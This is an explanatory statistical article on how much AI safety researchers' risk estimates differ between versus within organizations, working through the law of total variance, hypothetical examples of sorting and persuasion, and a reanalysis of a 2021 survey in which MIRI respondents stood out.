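# Differences in AI Risk Beliefs Between and Within AI Safety Organizations

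## What does it mean to split disagreement between and within organizations?

AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI systems could cause large-scale harm and how to prevent it, disagree widely about how likely that harm is. Surveys and press reports often reduce their views to one number, as in the headline "AI safety researchers put the risk at 25%". Readers can't tell from that number whether some organizations employ mostly worried people and others mostly calm ones, or whether every organization contains the whole range of opinion. A researcher's employer is a good guide to what that researcher believes in the first case but not in the second, where the disagreement is between colleagues. The law of total variance, an identity from probability theory, splits disagreement exactly into a part between organizations and a part within them, but using it requires data on both the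 researchers' estimates and their employers.

### Researchers, employers and risk estimates

AI safety researchers have no official licence or register. Most people who use the title work at AI companies (often called "labs", such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), nonprofits or universities, with a few in government. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey in which respondents classified themselves by what they were working on. The options included "AI safety researcher or professional", academic research and industry research.

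It can be hard to decide who counts as working in AI safety. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Yet at OpenAI and Anthropic Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model its basic abilities, according to the posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). A survey of risk beliefs that selected people by job title would therefore leave Coxon out. Selecting people by how worried they are would include Coxon, but worry is part of what the survey is trying to measure.

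A risk estimate, informally called "p(doom)", is the probability a person gives to a stated AI catastrophe, such as human extinction or permanent loss of control over AI. Evan Hubinger leads the Anthropic team that studies alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given 25% to things going "really, really badly", and that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has given 10% to 20% to extinction. Field cites a much wider range, from effectively zero for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

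Comparing risk estimates only makes sense when everyone has answered the same question. Hubinger was talking about extinction within ten years, while Amodei's phrase includes outcomes that leave people alive and has no such deadline, so the difference between their figures does not measure how much they disagree.

Disagreement within an organization is hard to infer from public remarks, as two examples from Google DeepMind show. Rohin Shah heads the company's work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work). Speaking personally in an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he said that catastrophic misalignment was plausible enough to justify a significant effort to prevent it, but that no argument had shown it to be the outcome to expect by default. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at the company, put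 the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post.

The two differ in tone but may not differ in belief, because a person can consistently hold that something has a 10% chance and that it will probably not happen. Shah gave no figure in that discussion and was talking about AI systems with the wrong goals, while Nanda's figure was for extinction.

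Other remarks from the same month suggest that colleagues' views vary, again without measuring how much. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports a post by Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, who wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. This is one insider's impression, but if he is right, estimates vary inside companies and tend to rise with seniority, so a survey that reached mainly junior staff would understate a company's average. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote, in a post that Zeteo reproduced, that he did not know what probability to put on literal extinction, and a survey could not include that answer in an average.

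### From opinions to a measured spread

People who post about extinction are self-selected, so their estimates are a poor sample of the field. A proper measurement starts from a sampling frame, the list from which a survey draws the people or organizations it invites. Field's survey was emailed to 1,090 people, of whom 111 answered. Most of those emailed had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The list also included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers from one Cambridge fellowship, ERA:AI. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, and most of them came from the fellowship. The results for safety researchers therefore largely describe ERA:AI participants, and a different list would have included different safety researchers with different employers.

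The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. It measures the centre of opinion but not the spread. The usual measure of spread is the variance, which is the average of the squared distances between each person's answer and the mean. Without the squaring, distances above and below the mean would cancel out to zero. The variance is in squared percentage points, an odd unit, so people often quote its square root, the standard deviation, which is in percentage points.

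Now suppose that every respondent has named one employer. Let w_j be organization j's share of all the people, m_j the mean estimate at that organization, s_j² the variance among its own staff, and m the mean of the whole field. The law of total variance states:

total variance = Σ w_j (m_j − m)² + Σ w_j s_j²

The symbol Σ means "add up over all organizations". The first sum is the between-organization variance, which measures how far the organizations' means spread around the field's mean, weighted by organization size. The second sum is the within-organization variance, which measures how far individuals spread around their own organization's mean, averaged over everyone. The between share is the between-organization variance divided by the total variance. It ranges from 0, when all organizations have the same mean, to 1, when people disagree only with those at other organizations.

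The split is exact. A person's difference from the field's mean is their difference from their organization's mean plus that organization's difference from the field's mean. Squaring this sum gives the square of each part plus twice their product. Within an organization, the second part is the same for everyone, and the first parts add up to zero because differences from a group's own mean always do. The products therefore add up to zero across the organization's staff, leaving only the two squares.

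### Eight researchers in two organizations

In a hypothetical field of eight researchers, four put the risk at 10% and four put it at 50%. The mean is 30%, and everyone is 20 points away from it, so the variance is 400 and the standard deviation is 20 points. The researchers work at two organizations, A and B, with four people at each. The table shows three ways of dividing them.

| Arrangement | Estimates at A | Estimates at B | Means of A and B | Between-organization variance | Within-organization variance | Between share |
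|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly mixed | 10, 10, 50, 50 | 10, 10, 50, 50 | 30 and 30 | 0 | 400 | 0% |
| Three-to-one | 10, 10, 10, 50 | 10, 50, 50, 50 | 20 and 40 | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| Fully sorted | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 10 and 50 | 400 | 0 | 100% |

In the three-to-one row, A's mean is 20 and B's is 40. Each is 10 points from the field's mean of 30, so the between-organization variance is 10 squared, or 100. At A, three people are 10 points below their organization's mean and one is 30 points above it. The squares are 100, 100, 100 and 900, which average 300. At B the differences are the same size but in the opposite direction, so the average is also 300, and that is the within-organization variance. The two parts add up to the total variance of 400.

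A's one worried researcher is 30 points above A's mean, and A's mean is 10 points below the field's, so twice the product of these differences is −600. Each of the three less worried colleagues is 10 points below A's mean and contributes +200, so the four values again cancel to zero.

Every row of the table has the same overall distribution of beliefs, with four people at 10% and four at 50%. A survey that did not ask about employers would produce the same chart, mean and variance for all three arrangements, so it could not show whether the disagreement lies between organizations or within them.

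Because variance is calculated from squared differences, a between share of 25% may look low for two organizations whose means are 20 points apart. With two organizations of equal size, the between-organization variance is the square of half the gap between their means, so doubling the gap from 20 points to 40 quadruples the variance from 100 to 400.

The between share also measures how well a person's employer predicts their belief. Somebody who knew only the field's mean would guess 30% for each of the eight people and be off by 20 points every time. In the three-to-one arrangement, somebody who also knew each person's employer would guess 20% for people at A and 40% for people at B. This would reduce the average squared error from 400 to 300, and that 25% reduction is the between share. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) would fall only from 20 points to about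 17. In the fully sorted arrangement, guesses based on employer would all be exactly right.

Size also matters, because the law of total variance weights each organization by its number of people. If one organization holds 5% of the field and its mean is 40 points above the mean of everyone else, that gap produces a between-organization variance of 76. The same gap between two equal halves of the field produces 400. A small organization known for its extreme views can therefore account for little of the field's total disagreement.

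Field's published results show the same effect in real answers, though for kinds of work instead of employers. Respondents rated the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry professionals 3.57. Despite these large differences, only about a fifth of the disagreement was between the groups. The standard deviation over the whole sample was 1.19, which gives a variance of about 1.4, and the variance of the group means, weighted by group size, was a little under 0.3. The share is small because academics, who were two thirds of the sample, averaged close to the overall mean, while safety researchers, who averaged far from it, were fewer than one in ten. This rough figure describes machine-learning experts at large, so it is not an estimate of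 how much disagreement among safety organizations is between them.

### Limits of the between share

The between share does not show who is right. Organizations could agree perfectly with each other and all be badly wrong. If every estimate in the example were 20 points higher, four researchers would be at 30% and four at 70%. The mean would rise to 50%, but every variance in the table, and therefore every between share, would stay the same.

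A high between share also doesn't mean that the organizations are far apart. If everyone at A says 10% and everyone at B says 12%, the between share is 100%, even though the gap is only two percentage points. In the three-to-one arrangement, the gap is ten times as wide, but the share is only 25%. The share can also rise without the gap changing. If A's mean stays at 20% and B's at 40% while colleagues' estimates move closer together, reducing the within-organization variance from 300 to 100, the between share rises from 25% to 50%. Anyone who reports a between share should therefore also give the gap in percentage points.

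A single survey may not reveal what caused a division, because the results can look the same whether researchers joined employers who already shared their views, changed their minds after arriving, or left the field. Chance alone can also produce a between share above zero, and easily does in small groups. Of the 70 ways to choose which four of the eight researchers work at A, 36 mix the views evenly, 32 give a three-to-one split, and 2 sort the field completely. If the eight were assigned at random, the between share would be 25% almost half the time and would average about 14%.

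This effect shrinks as the number of people per organization grows. If 200 researchers are randomly assigned to two organizations, the between share averages about half a percent. If 100 researchers are randomly assigned to 20 organizations, it averages about 19%. A between share of 19% is therefore strong evidence of a real division in the field of 200, but no evidence of one in the field of 100.

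## Can sorting widen the gaps between organizations and leave the field unchanged?

If researchers change employers but nobody changes their estimate or enters or leaves the field, the gaps between organizations can grow while the field's overall distribution of belief stays the same. A high between-organization share of the variation in belief doesn't prove that sorting occurred, because departures and persuasion can raise that share by about as much.

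In the three-to-one arrangement, the estimates are 10%, 10%, 10% and 50% at A and 10%, 50%, 50% and 50% at B, and differences between the two organizations account for 25% of the variance.

### Changing jobs without changing minds

Suppose the only 50% researcher at A takes a job at B. A now has three people, all at 10%, and B has five people with a mean of 42%. The gap between the means has grown from 20 points to 32. A's mean is 20 points below the field's and B's is 12 points above it, so the between-organization variance is 240 (3/8 × 400 + 5/8 × 144). The between-organization share of total variance has risen from 25% to 60%.

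The field still has four people at 10% and four at 50%, so its mean is still 30% and its variance is still 400. Sorting leaves both unchanged for any number of people and organizations, because they depend only on the list of estimates and a job change alters only a person's employer. Since the total variance is fixed, any increase in the variance between organizations is matched by an equal decrease in the variance within them. Here the between part rose by 140 and the within part fell from 300 to 160.

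This assumes that each person counts equally. Someone who averaged the two organizations' means without weighting them by size would get 30% before the move and 26% after it, and might report that researchers had become less worried.

Sorting can also happen as a field grows, without anyone changing jobs. Suppose eight newcomers arrive in the original arrangement, and the four at 10% join A while the four at 50% join B. A's mean falls to 15% and B's rises to 45%. The field has doubled in size, but its mean and variance are the same as before, and the between-organization share of the variance is 56%.

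Many job changes do not sort people by their beliefs about risk. If one of A's 10% researchers had moved to B, the between share would have fallen to about 7%. AI companies often hire each other's staff, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes them as hiring from the same small pool of researchers. Its main example is Lilian Weng, who left the startup Thinking Machines Lab for health reasons and to find a more focused job, and was soon reported to be returning to OpenAI. Neither reason concerns the probability of a catastrophe. Moves like that tend to bring the between share back toward the level expected by chance, so high turnover is not evidence of sorting.

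### Why similar people end up together

The best-known account of how organizations come to be made up of similar people is the attraction-selection-attrition model, which the organizational psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed in "The People Make the Place" (1987). In *People Management in Work Organizations*, Schneider (2020) writes that what an organization is depends on who is attracted to it, whom it selects and who stays. For example, he says that accounting firms and advertising agencies differ because different kinds of people go into those occupations.

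The same steps could occur in AI safety. A researcher who expects a catastrophe may not apply to a company building AI, the company may prefer applicants who share its view of the problem, and an employee who disagrees with their colleagues may eventually quit. Each step would make colleagues more alike. But Schneider's model concerns the make-up of a single organization, and the effect on the field depends on where recruits come from and where leavers go. If a dissenter moves to another AI safety organization, this sorting alone doesn't change the field's average risk estimate, but the average can change if the dissenter leaves the field, for example to work at a bank.

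Early evidence for the attraction step was thin. In *Do People Make the Place?*, Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988) measured fourteen psychological needs in university students, most of them close to graduating. The students then watched video clips of job interviews at two imaginary companies, one that rewarded individual performance and one that rewarded collective effort, and had to accept an offer from one of them. The researchers expected the two groups to differ in their needs for achievement and affiliation. They differed only in achievement, so the students drawn to each company were much alike. The choice was hypothetical, and the study didn't test hiring or quitting, but the result is still a reason not to assume that people with different outlooks will separate by themselves.

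Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, argue that competing forces push organizations toward both similar and varied workforces. Varied workforces tend to have more conflict and turnover, but some studies link variety to innovation and better strategic decisions, which gives employers a reason to want it. Jackson and Chung also warn against mistaking one kind of similarity for another. For example, a researcher who measures only personality may attribute to it an effect that comes from occupation.

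The warning applies to risk estimates too. People may choose an employer for its salaries, its city or the kind of research it does, and those preferences may correlate with their beliefs about risk. Sorting would then raise the share of variation between organizations even if nobody cared what their colleagues believed, just as it does when people seek out colleagues who agree with them.

### What economists learned from sorting by skill

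Economists have measured a similar separation by skill. In *Wage Inequality and Segregation by Skill*, Kremer and Maskin (1996) asked whether high- and low-skill workers were increasingly working in separate firms. Their segregation index is the between share, calculated for skill.

They also worked out how to correct the index for chance, which by itself produces an average of 1/K when many firms each hire K workers at random. For N people in J organizations, their corrected index is:

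corrected share = 1 − (1 − between share) × (N − 1)/(N − J)

In the three-to-one arrangement, N is 8 and J is 2, and the correction cuts the share from 25% to 12.5%. After the worried researcher moves to B, it cuts the share from 60% to 53%. The corrected share can be negative, which means colleagues are less alike than random hiring would make them. The correction removes the average effect of chance, but it can't separate sorting from other causes, such as persuasion among colleagues, which also raises the corrected share.

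In American manufacturing, Kremer and Maskin found that the index for production workers' wages rose from 0.76 in 1975 to 0.80 in 1986. It rose because the variance between plants grew by 63%, while the variance within plants grew by 30%. Both would have grown by the same percentage if wages had spread out without workers regrouping, and the variance within plants would have shrunk if workers had regrouped while the overall spread of wages stayed fixed. Workers therefore appear to have regrouped while wages also spread out overall, although wages are an imperfect measure of skill and a plant's pay policy can also make its workers' wages alike.

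Later work on American earnings also found growth in total inequality, which reshuffling workers on fixed earnings can't produce. Hammond (2016), in *The "Why" in Wage Segregation*, quotes a study in which Song and colleagues attribute over two thirds of the growth in earnings inequality from 1981 to 2013 to rising variance between firms.

Kremer and Maskin's theory also suggests that a field might start to sort when the spread of skill widens. They take the distribution of skill as given because it changes more slowly than who works with whom. Each firm in their model pairs a manager with an assistant, and its output is the assistant's skill multiplied by the square of the manager's. Mixed pairs are the most productive as long as the better worker is less than about 1.6 times as skilled as the other. Beyond that point, total output is higher when equals work together, so the mixed firms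 break up.

Two researchers who put AI risk at 10% and 15% can probably agree on a research plan more easily than two at 1% and 90%, even though beliefs don't multiply together to determine a firm's output as skills might. If so, opinions in the field could spread out first and then lead researchers to sort into different organizations by belief. An increase in total variance would show that something besides sorting had happened, but it would not rule out sorting.

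### Leaving the field and joining it

If the worried researcher at A in the three-to-one arrangement leaves the field, seven people remain. A has three researchers at 10%, and B is unchanged, with a mean of 40%. The field's mean falls from 30% to 27.1%, and its variance falls slightly, to about 392. The between-organization variance is about 220, so the between share is 56%.

At A, this looks the same as sorting. The same person has left, and the mean of those remaining has dropped from 20% to 10% although none of them has changed their mind. But B has not gained anybody, so the field as a whole now appears less worried, only because one worried person is no longer counted.

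Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, gave this mechanism its popular name. Physicists can cool a cloud of trapped atoms by letting the fastest ones escape, because these carry more energy than average. Yudkowsky suggested that, similarly, a group's most sceptical members can leave first after a shock such as a failed prophecy, which raises the group's average level of commitment.

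*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* gives the example of a mailing list on which a few members insulted every libertarian. Most of the libertarians left, and most of those who stayed stopped posting, so the list shifted to the left. The essay's examples are anecdotes, with no count of what members believed before and after. Still, this one shows that members who go quiet can be mistaken for members who have left. Similarly, a worried researcher who stays at A but doesn't answer a survey has the same effect on its results as one who has left the field.

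Evaporative cooling describes departures from one group, whether people join a rival group or give up on the subject. Most reports about AI companies don't separate the two cases either. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence remained at the company, but this figure doesn't show how many left the field. Joe Benton stayed in AI safety after leaving Anthropic's safety team, moving to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI companies' systems (Benton, 2026, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*).

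The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, asks safety-minded staff to quit frontier AI companies and says that groups like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, need people like them. If the most worried employees join such nonprofits, the gap between companies and nonprofits will widen, but the distribution of beliefs across the field will not change. If they leave for unrelated work instead, the field's average level of worry will fall. Bengio also grants that there are real reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that outsiders lack. Some very worried people will presumably stay for those reasons, which limits how far sorting can go.

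Selective entry, where people with some risk estimates are more likely to join the field than others, also changes the average. Suppose one new researcher with a 50% risk estimate joins B in the original arrangement. The field's mean rises to 32.2%, its variance falls to about 395, and the share of variance between organizations rises to 30%. If a field recruits heavily from people who already fear AI, its average could rise for years even if no researcher became more worried.

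### Persuasion inside an organization

Assimilation, unlike sorting, changes what people believe. Suppose everyone in the original arrangement moves halfway toward their organization's mean. A's mean is 20%, so its three calm researchers go from 10% to 15% and its worried one goes from 50% to 35%. At B, the calm researcher rises to 25% and the three worried ones fall to 45%.

Neither organization's mean has changed, so the between-organization variance is still 100. Distances from the mean within each organization have halved, and because variance uses squared distances, the within-organization variance has fallen to a quarter, from 300 to 75. Total variance is now 175, and the between-organization share is 57%.

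More generally, suppose that everyone moves a fraction λ of the way toward their organization's mean. A person who started at x, in an organization with mean m_j, ends at m_j + (1 − λ)(x − m_j). Every distance from the mean shrinks by a factor of 1 − λ, so the within-organization variance is multiplied by (1 − λ)². If the between and within parts started at V_b and V_w, then:

new between share = V_b / (V_b + (1 − λ)² V_w)

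When λ is about 0.53, the share reaches 60%, the same as when the worried researcher changed jobs. But the gap between A and B is still 20 points, compared with 32 after the job change.

Assimilation can't create a gap between organizations that have the same average belief. If both organizations start with two people at 10% and two at 50%, everybody moves toward 30% and the between-organization share of the variance stays at zero. Some other process has to separate the averages before assimilation can make the gap more visible.

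The field's mean stays at 30% in this example only because the pull is equally strong in both directions. If the calm researchers moved halfway and the worried ones didn't, the mean would rise to about 34%. Colleagues also don't always settle on the middle. They might follow a founder or the most senior people on the team, which would shift the organization's own mean.

### News that reaches everyone

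Some changes in belief have little to do with colleagues. Bengio writes that ChatGPT's release made him realize how much further AI had advanced than he had assumed, and that he then decided to devote his life to reducing the risks. An event that moves everyone's estimate at the same time is a common shock. A shock that adds the same number of points to every estimate raises the field's mean but doesn't change the variances. If a shock instead multiplies every estimate by 1.5, so that 10% becomes 15% and 50% becomes 75%, the mean rises from 30% to 45%. Both parts of the variance grow by a factor of 2.25, so the share remains 25%.

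Several events in 2026 could have been such a shock. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, lists an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, among the events that had raised the stakes before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's announcement. Both accounts are mainly about the public. Safety researchers may have reacted less, since many had been thinking about the same dangers for years.

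A shock may also affect one organization more than another, for instance when only its own staff know the details of an incident. If everyone at B becomes 20 points more worried and nobody at A does, the gap between the means doubles to 40 points. The between-organization variance rises to 400 while the within-organization variance stays at 300, so the between-organization share is 57%. If everyone at A becomes 20 points more worried instead, both means are 40% and the share drops to zero.

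### How the processes combine

These processes can easily overlap in one person's career. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for METR in September 2026. According to 刘 (2026), in *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Engels had long put the chance of losing control of AI above 20%. His concern therefore predated the move, as sorting requires, but recent events had reportedly deepened it.

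Sorting can also increase the effect of later assimilation. If the worried researcher stays at A and everyone's estimate then shifts halfway toward their organization's mean, that researcher ends at 35%. If the researcher first moves to B, where the mean becomes 42%, the same halfway shift leads to 46%. The field's mean is 30% in both cases, but the between share is 86% when the job change comes first and 57% with assimilation alone. The order also matters, because the share is 77% if everyone assimilates first and the researcher then takes an estimate of 35% to B.

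That calculation keeps the strength of the pull fixed at one half. The pull might instead grow as organizations become more uniform, because a researcher surrounded by people who agree hears fewer objections. Kremer and Maskin suggest something similar about skill: workers in segregated firms have fewer chances to learn from more skilled colleagues, so their skills may fall further behind, which encourages more segregation. They present this as speculation, and applying it to beliefs about AI is also speculative.

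In Yudkowsky's account, the people who remain may also encourage one another to become more extreme than any of them was at the start. Suppose the worried researcher leaves the field and the three left at A persuade one another to lower their estimates from 10% to 5%. The field's mean falls to 25%, and its total variance rises from 400 to about 471. If people only moved toward their organization's existing mean, the total variance could not rise.

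Job changes unrelated to belief work against the widening of gaps between organizations. Researchers who have absorbed one organization's views carry them to the next, and if enough people move, persuasion makes views converge across the whole field rather than separately within each organization.

### The arithmetic side by side

Each row of the table applies one change to the original three-to-one arrangement.

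| Process | Field mean | Total variance | Between-organization variance | Within-organization variance | Between share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | 400 | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| Sorting: A's worried researcher moves to B | 30% | 400 | 240 | 160 | 60% |
| Sorting of newcomers: four at 10% join A, four at 50% join B | 30% | 400 | 225 | 175 | 56% |
| Selective exit: A's worried researcher leaves the field | 27.1% | 391.8 | 220.4 | 171.4 | 56% |
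| Selective entry: a newcomer at 50% joins B | 32.2% | 395.1 | 119.5 | 275.6 | 30% |
| Assimilation: everyone moves halfway to their organization's mean | 30% | 175 | 100 | 75 | 57% |
| Common shock: everyone rises by 20 points | 50% | 400 | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| Uneven shock: everyone at B rises by 20 points | 40% | 700 | 400 | 300 | 57% |

Both kinds of sorting, selective exit, assimilation and the uneven shock produce between-organization shares of 56% to 60%, so nobody could use the share from a single survey to tell these five rows apart. The common shock is just as hard to detect, because it leaves the share at its starting value.

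The means and total variances do differ, but only someone who knows their earlier values can use them to tell sorting from assimilation. A total variance of 175 in a single survey doesn't show that it used to be 400. Even a complete list of answers and employers would not be enough. After assimilation, A has three people at 15% and one at 35%, and B has one at 25% and three at 45%. Eight people who had always held those views could have reached the same arrangement by changing jobs.

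An earlier survey would rule out some explanations, but when several processes happen together, one can still mask the effects of another. Suppose the worried researcher leaves the field, and news then raises the other seven researchers' estimates by 2.9 points each. The mean returns to 30%, the total variance is 392 and the between share is 56%. These figures are almost the same as those produced by sorting.

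## How much of the disagreement lay between organizations in the 2021 survey that recorded them?

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked people at several organizations for two risk estimates and, optionally, their employer. Among the 27 who named an employer, differences between organizations accounted for 58% of the variance in the first estimate and 61% in the second. Almost all of this came from the difference between MIRI's respondents and everyone else. Among the other four organizations, knowing someone's employer was about as useful for guessing their estimates as a random label.

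The survey records beliefs from a year and a half before ChatGPT's release, and it covers a few dozen people in what was then a very small field.

### Who received the questions

The survey grew out of an argument over Joe Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), which put the chance of a catastrophe from such AI before 2070 at about 5%. Bensinger thought this far too low, and in the comments repeated a claim from 2017 that most AI safety researchers gave higher numbers. Carlsmith answered that this conflicted somewhat with his own evidence about researchers outside MIRI. Another commenter offered to bet against Bensinger's claim.

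For *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, Bensinger (2021) sent two questions to about 117 people and received 44 replies, a response rate of 38%. The first, the research question, asked how likely it was that too little technical AI safety research would make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. The second, the misalignment question, asked the same about AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. Neither question had a deadline or was limited to extinction.

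According to a note on what "too little" meant, respondents were to compare the real future with that of a similar world that had made a huge effort, for instance by having ten thousand top researchers work on safety for 200 subjective years before anyone built AGI. Someone who thought misalignment would stay dangerous even after all that work could, without contradiction, give a lower answer to the research question than to the misalignment question.

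Bensinger sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives shared it within OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. He asked the representatives to include everyone who researched long-term AI topics or had done a lot of such research.

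Organizations selected people for the survey in different ways. FHI's representative chose a broad group, including perhaps five to eight people who might not have qualified. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes posted the survey in an 85-person chat channel and told people to reply only if they fitted the description, so OpenAI's part of the 117 is her guess at how many people fitted it.

The survey gives no average for Google DeepMind or for Anthropic's founding staff. No respondent named DeepMind as an employer, and the results did not give people who had left OpenAI a separate label. Bensinger (2023), in *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, later described those people as belonging to "what would become Anthropic".

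### What people at each organization answered

The mean answer across all respondents was about 30% on the research question and 40% on the misalignment question, with medians of 20% and 30%. Bensinger gave the averages by organization in comments under *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*. The counts and ranges below come from the individual answers, which he released without names.

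| Employer named | Replies | Misalignment question: mean (range) | Research question: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% (66–98%) | 70% (26–98%) |
| CHAI or UC Berkeley | 2 | 39% (15–63%) | 39% (10–68%) |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 35% (6–50%) | 16% (5–25%) |
| FHI | 10 | 27% (10–56%) | 19% (8–50%) |
| OpenAI | 6 | 21% (2–30%) | 13% (2–25%) |
| None | 17 | 45% (3–95%) | 33% (3–92%) |

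One of the 17 people who named no employer gave ranges instead of single numbers, so the means leave that person out.

CHAI's 39% on the research question is the average of two people's answers, 10% and 68%. MIRI had by far the highest average, but its five respondents also differed widely on how much more safety research could help. Their answers to the research question had a standard deviation of 28 points, about the same as for all 27 people who named an employer. Their answers to the misalignment question were closer together, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

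Open Philanthropy's average more than doubles from the research question to the misalignment question. Two of its four respondents answered 50% to the misalignment question, and their comments suggest why. One considered work on how AI is deployed very important but didn't count it as technical research. The other included futures in which human preferences depend so much on circumstance that an AI could only shape them into something arbitrary, while acknowledging that this wasn't a central example of what the question meant. Some of the disagreement in the table therefore comes from different interpretations of the questions rather than different beliefs about AI.

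### A minimum share from the averages alone

Even without the individual answers, the published averages are enough to show that a substantial part of the disagreement lay between organizations. Of the 27 people with a named employer, five were at MIRI, with a mean of 70% on the research question. The other 22 had a mean of 18.7%. For two groups, the between-organization variance is the product of their shares of the people, multiplied by the square of the gap between their means:

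(5/27) × (22/27) × 51.3² ≈ 397

The total variance is unknown at this point, but it has an upper limit because nobody can answer below 0% or above 100%. For any answer x in that range, x² is at most 100x. The average of the squared answers is therefore at most 100m, where m is the mean. The variance equals the average of the squares minus m², so:

total variance ≤ 100m − m² = m(100 − m)

Because the 27 answers average 28.2%, their variance can be at most about 2,020, which would require everyone to answer either 0% or 100%. The variance between MIRI and the rest is 397, so it makes up at least about 20% of the total. The same calculation gives a minimum of 17% to 18% for the misalignment question, where the two groups' means were 80% and 27.8%.

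Separating the other 22 people into their four organizations would raise these figures unless all four had the same mean. Variance between those four organizations is currently counted as variance within a single group, and separating them would add it to the between-organization total.

### The full split

The actual answers were much less extreme than a mixture of 0% and 100%, so the total variance is far below the limit and the between-organization share is far above the minimum. For the research question, individual answers have a variance of 753, compared with a limit of 2,020. The last column of the next table gives the average share expected if organization labels were assigned at random.

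| Comparison | Question | Total variance | Between-organization variance | Between share | Expected from random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI and everyone else | Research | 753 | 397 | 53% | 4% |
| MIRI and everyone else | Misalignment | 722 | 412 | 57% | 4% |
| All five organizations | Research | 753 | 437 | 58% | 15% |
| All five organizations | Misalignment | 722 | 441 | 61% | 15% |
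| Four organizations, without MIRI | Research | 259 | 48 | 19% | 14% |
| Four organizations, without MIRI | Misalignment | 337 | 36 | 11% | 14% |

Splitting respondents into five groups instead of two raises the between-group share by only about five percentage points. Using the overall mean to guess each person's answer to the research question would typically be off by 27 points, and knowing everyone's employer would reduce the typical error to 18. Among the 22 people outside MIRI, knowing the employer reduces it only from 16 points to about 14.5.

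MIRI's staff were 19% of the respondents who named an employer. If they had been 5%, with the same average and spread in each group, the share of the disagreement on the research question that lay between MIRI and everyone else would have been about 30% instead of 53%.

### Comparing the shares with chance

If somebody shuffled the employers' names among the respondents, the expected between share for n people in k groups would be:

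expected share = (k − 1)/(n − 1)

Soch (2025) proves this for normally distributed errors in *Mean, mode and median of the coefficient of determination*. Risk estimates bunched near 10% are not normally distributed, but the result still holds for shuffled labels. Let S² be the sum of squared distances from the overall mean, divided by n − 1. The mean of a randomly chosen group of n_j people has a variance of S²(1/n_j − 1/n). Multiplying by n_j gives that group's expected contribution to the between-organization sum of squares, S²(1 − n_j/n). These contributions add up to S²(k − 1) over all k groups, because the group sizes add up to n. Dividing this by the total sum of squares, S²(n − 1), gives the formula.

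With 27 people, the share expected by chance is 1/26 (about 4%) for two groups and 4/26 (about 15%) for five, far below the observed shares of 53% to 61%. The observed shares are still somewhat too high as estimates for a larger population. In *Negative estimate of variance-accounted-for effect size*, Okada (2016) ran simulations with four small groups and found that the uncorrected share was too high on average under every condition he tried. The correction that Kremer and Maskin applied to firms lowers the 58% share to about 50%.

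The sample is small enough to count how often a random choice of five respondents would produce a gap as large as MIRI's. There are 80,730 ways to choose five of the 27, and only 28 of them, about one in 2,900, give a mean of 70% or more on the research question. On the misalignment question, no other group of five has a mean as high as MIRI's, because MIRI's five respondents gave the five highest answers.

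This count makes the result look stronger than it is if MIRI gets its own group only because its answers were high. Any of the five organizations could have stood out, at the top or the bottom, which makes ten possibilities. Multiplying the probability for the research question by ten to allow for this gives about 0.35%, which is still small.

People also seem to have expected MIRI to stand out. Before the results appeared, a reader named Michael predicted a mean of 40% at MIRI and 7% elsewhere on the research question, and another reader guessed 60% for MIRI and between 8% and 18% for each of the other organizations on the misalignment question. Both readers' guesses were almost all too low, but they correctly identified MIRI as the outlier.

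Without MIRI, the share of disagreement that lies between organizations is slightly above the chance level on the research question and slightly below it on the misalignment question. These results don't support Bensinger's impression from his chart that there was a fair amount of disagreement between organizations and between types of researcher even ignoring MIRI. Even the 19% depends heavily on CHAI's two respondents. Without them it drops to 5%, compared with the 11% that random labels would give.

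The type of work doesn't explain much either. Outside MIRI, technical safety researchers averaged 21% on the research question and strategy researchers 12%, but on the misalignment question the two groups averaged 29% and 28%. With only 22 people, though, the survey could easily have missed real differences of five or ten points between, say, FHI and OpenAI, so it is weak evidence that these organizations agreed.

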